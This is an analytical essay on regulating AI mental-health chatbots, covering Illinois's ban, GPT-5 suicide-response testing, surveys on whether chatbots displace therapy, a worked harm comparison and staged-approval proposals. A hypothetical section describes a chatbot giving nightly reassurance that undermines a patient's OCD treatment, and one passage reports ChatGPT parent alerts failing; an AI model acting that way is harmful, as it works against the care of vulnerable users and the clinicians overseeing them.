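On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 gave the response OpenAI wanted 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations likely to cause failures, so the remaining 9 per cent does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI also set the standard, and the clinicians who rated responses for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. A safeguard can also fail after the model has replied. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed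 to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that ChatGPT's alerts did not reach parents as they should have.

### The objection to keeping providers out

In Illinois, a clinic may not offer a chatbot that comforts distressed people at night, even under supervision. The same people can get comfort from a general chatbot, which doesn't claim to be therapy and may fall under the act's self-help exemption. A clinic could screen its users and keep someone on call, and a licensing board can discipline it, yet the rule restricts the clinic and not the general chatbot's provider.

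INSEAD Knowledge's *Could AI tools actually help us feel better* argues that AI often replaces "nothing". It reports an American study in which young Black men were the most likely to turn to language models for mental health support, and links this to cost, gaps in insurance, too few providers and stigma. Harper adds that companies already call their products "wellness coaches" or "AI companions" to avoid clinical safety requirements. A ban on AI therapy gives them another reason to do so.

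The objection depends on two uncertain assumptions: that the clinic's chatbot would be safer than ChatGPT, and that people would switch to it. In a small trial, Kuta, Novak and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between a therapy chatbot and ChatGPT. Most people who want support at two in the morning will open an app they already have.

### The reply

Defenders of the rule can answer that approving a weak product makes it seem more trustworthy than it is. KFF found that only 16 per cent of adults who have not used AI for mental health advice trust it to be reliable on the subject, compared with 62 per cent of those who have. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) found that more Americans think chatbots hurt people seeking support for loneliness, depression or stress than think they help. A regulator's approval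 could reassure people who are now wary of these tools, including some who have a therapist or would otherwise have looked for one.

Generative AI has a small average benefit for depression, so a person who gave up effective therapy for it could lose a lot. Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, told Scientific American that current chatbots are not good enough to provide mental health support.

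This is a good argument against a low standard for approval but a weaker one against any approval at all. Evans's association seems open to approval. His colleague Vaile Wright praised the testing of Therabot and told The Public's Radio that the country needs all the good therapists it can get, human or bot. Withholding approval also doesn't prevent misplaced trust. Among people who use AI for health information, 65 per cent told KFF that a major or minor reason was that they thought it was as reliable as a health care provider.

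### Does a chatbot replace a therapist or lead to one?

Much of this dispute is about whether people use AI in place of professional care. Ueda and colleagues asked 511 people who used AI for mental health and had ever seen a professional whether they now went more or less often. Twenty-eight per cent said less, 57 per cent the same and 14 per cent more.

| AI users | Less often | About the same | More often |
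|---|---|---|---|
| Currently seeing a professional (172) | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past (339) | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users (83) | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |

The table doesn't show whether AI draws more people away from care than towards it. Everyone in the second row had stopped seeing a professional, and some had presumably just finished treatment. A woman who began using ChatGPT in May and completed a course of therapy in June would truthfully answer "less often", even if ChatGPT had nothing to do with it. The first row has the opposite bias because it leaves out anyone who gave up therapy for a chatbot.

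Ueda and colleagues also did not ask the question of the 127 AI users who had never seen a professional, the group that matters most to the dispute. Without a chatbot, some of them might have seen one, while others still would never have gone.

KFF found that 42 per cent of people who used AI for mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Many may already have had one, so this doesn't show that AI led them to seek care. Seven per cent of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional care, so a chatbot's answer could lead them to seek it or not.

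To settle more of the question, researchers could run a randomised trial that offers a chatbot to half of a group of people without a clinician. A year later, they could record how many people in each half had seen a professional and how their mental health was. The trial would need to include people who had never sought care, because people on a waiting list have already decided to seek it.

Researchers could also use the state bans as a test, comparing Illinois with a similar state that has no ban, before and after August 2025. The second state is needed because chatbot use was rising everywhere. If the objection is right, use of therapy chatbots should fall in Illinois, use of general chatbots should rise to replace it, and first appointments with professionals should hardly change. If the reply is right, appointments should rise. Insurance claims and companies' usage records would be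 far more informative than national polls, which are too small for this. A sample the size of KFF's would include only about 50 people from Illinois, perhaps eight of whom had used AI for mental health.

### A rough comparison of harms

This example uses invented numbers to show what the answer depends on. Of 1,000 people who want help for depression, 400 see a clinician under an assistive-only rule, 300 use a general chatbot and 300 get no help. In a year, 2 per cent of those with a clinician and 5 per cent of everyone else come to serious harm from any cause, a total of 8 + 15 + 15 = 38 people.

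Suppose that a regulator approves a therapy chatbot, that all 300 users of general chatbots switch to it, and that 100 of the people who had no help start using it. Suppose also that 4 per cent of its users come to serious harm. The main uncertainties are how safe such a chatbot would be and how many people would leave their clinicians for it.

| Harm among users of the approved chatbot | Nobody leaves a clinician | 100 people leave a clinician |
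|---|---|---|
| 4% | 34 harmed | 36 harmed |
| 4.8% | about 37 harmed | 40 harmed |

Approval does better than the rule's 38 in every case but the last. With the safer product, 200 of the 400 clients would have to leave their clinicians before approval stopped helping. With the weaker one, about 29 would be enough. In general, approval reduces harm when

(people who switch from something worse) × (reduction in their risk) > (people who leave a clinician) × (increase in their risk).

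Anyone who counts only the 400 people in care will always find that approval does harm or makes no difference, because everything on the left-hand side concerns people without a clinician. Much of the public argument for the rule leaves those people out.

The assumption about general chatbots matters just as much. If their risk were also 4 per cent, people who switched from them would gain nothing. In that case, 35 people would be harmed under the rule and 34 with approval, and 50 people leaving their clinicians would cancel the difference.

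A shortage of clinicians complicates the reply, because a client who leaves frees a place for someone else. Drawing people away from human care therefore does not necessarily increase harm overall. If 100 people left their clinicians for the safer product and 100 people with no help took their places, 33 people would come to harm, slightly fewer than if nobody had left. The clients who left would still be worse off, though, and where people go without care because they can't pay, they may not be able to take the freed places.

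### Between sessions

Many people with a therapist also use chatbots. Of the 398 people in the survey by Ueda and colleagues who were currently seeing a professional, 172 (43 per cent) also used AI for mental health in a typical week. In a survey of more than 1,200 American psychologists reported by Scientific American, 35 per cent said they had patients who used AI as an extra therapist.

A therapist may never hear that a patient uses a chatbot for mental health advice. Among adolescents and young adults who had done so, 63 per cent had told nobody. Use was highest, at 28 per cent, among those who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor.

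Using a chatbot between therapy sessions can undo the work of the sessions. Suppose a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder is learning to leave the house without checking the stove, which means putting up with the doubt until it fades. Each evening he asks a chatbot whether the stove could start a fire, and it explains why a fire is unlikely. No single answer is false or dangerous, but he is getting the reassurance his therapist wants him to do without. His therapist may have reviewed all the AI-drafted text in his file and still not know why he isn't improving.

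His therapist can ask about these conversations, ideally without disapproval, and agree with him on what he will and won't use a chatbot for. She could also offer a supervised chatbot that follows the treatment plan, where the law allows. Nicholas Jacobson, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cautions that the chatbot and the therapist would need to pursue the same aims by the same methods. He compares this with coordination between several therapists treating one patient, which he says most therapists won't do.

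### Options in between

Jacobson's own proposal amounts to staged approval. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration would set the level of human oversight for each tool based on its intended use, risk and safety record. They could enforce this through compulsory reporting and regular audits. Staff might read every conversation with a new chatbot at first, and later only those it flagged.

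The early stages would use up the clinicians' time that the chatbot is supposed to save. They would also have to be large, because by the usual rule of thumb a company would need about 3,000 users without a single serious harm to show that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. Even that would not show that the chatbot had caused fewer harms than the alternatives. Arthur Kleinman wants a human always in the loop, so he would reject any later stage without one. He points to research in which AI performed adequately on multiple-choice medical questions but not in real conversations with patients.

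The Academy also compares a chatbot used without a clinician to an over-the-counter medicine, which a regulator would hold to the claims on its label. But a company can change a chatbot overnight, as happened with Tessa, while a medicine stays the same from one packet to the next. Alison Darcy partly addresses this problem by suggesting that companies monitor chatbots for drift in their behaviour, test them periodically for failures and publish what they find after release.

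Another option is to allow direct use only for low-risk tasks, such as appointments and standard advice on sleep, as Daniel Barron suggests. But people at high risk may also use a chatbot for these tasks. Someone who asks for help with insomnia, for example, may later mention that he hopes not to wake up. Barron insists on clear protocols for when to seek help, so even a sleep chatbot would need to recognise that remark and have a service to refer him to.

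Flathers and colleagues consider giving clinicians treatment information and everyone else a referral. A chatbot would then have to distinguish clinicians from other users. It could require proof of a licence or guess from the way a person writes, but people could easily fool the second method, and it might treat less educated users unfairly. Flathers and colleagues prefer cautious general information for everybody, with frequent audits of what the models recommend. Even sound information about binge-eating disorder, though, can harm a person who actually has bulimia. But a referral does little for people who turned to AI because they could not afford a provider. About a third of the lower-income users in KFF's poll gave that as a major reason.
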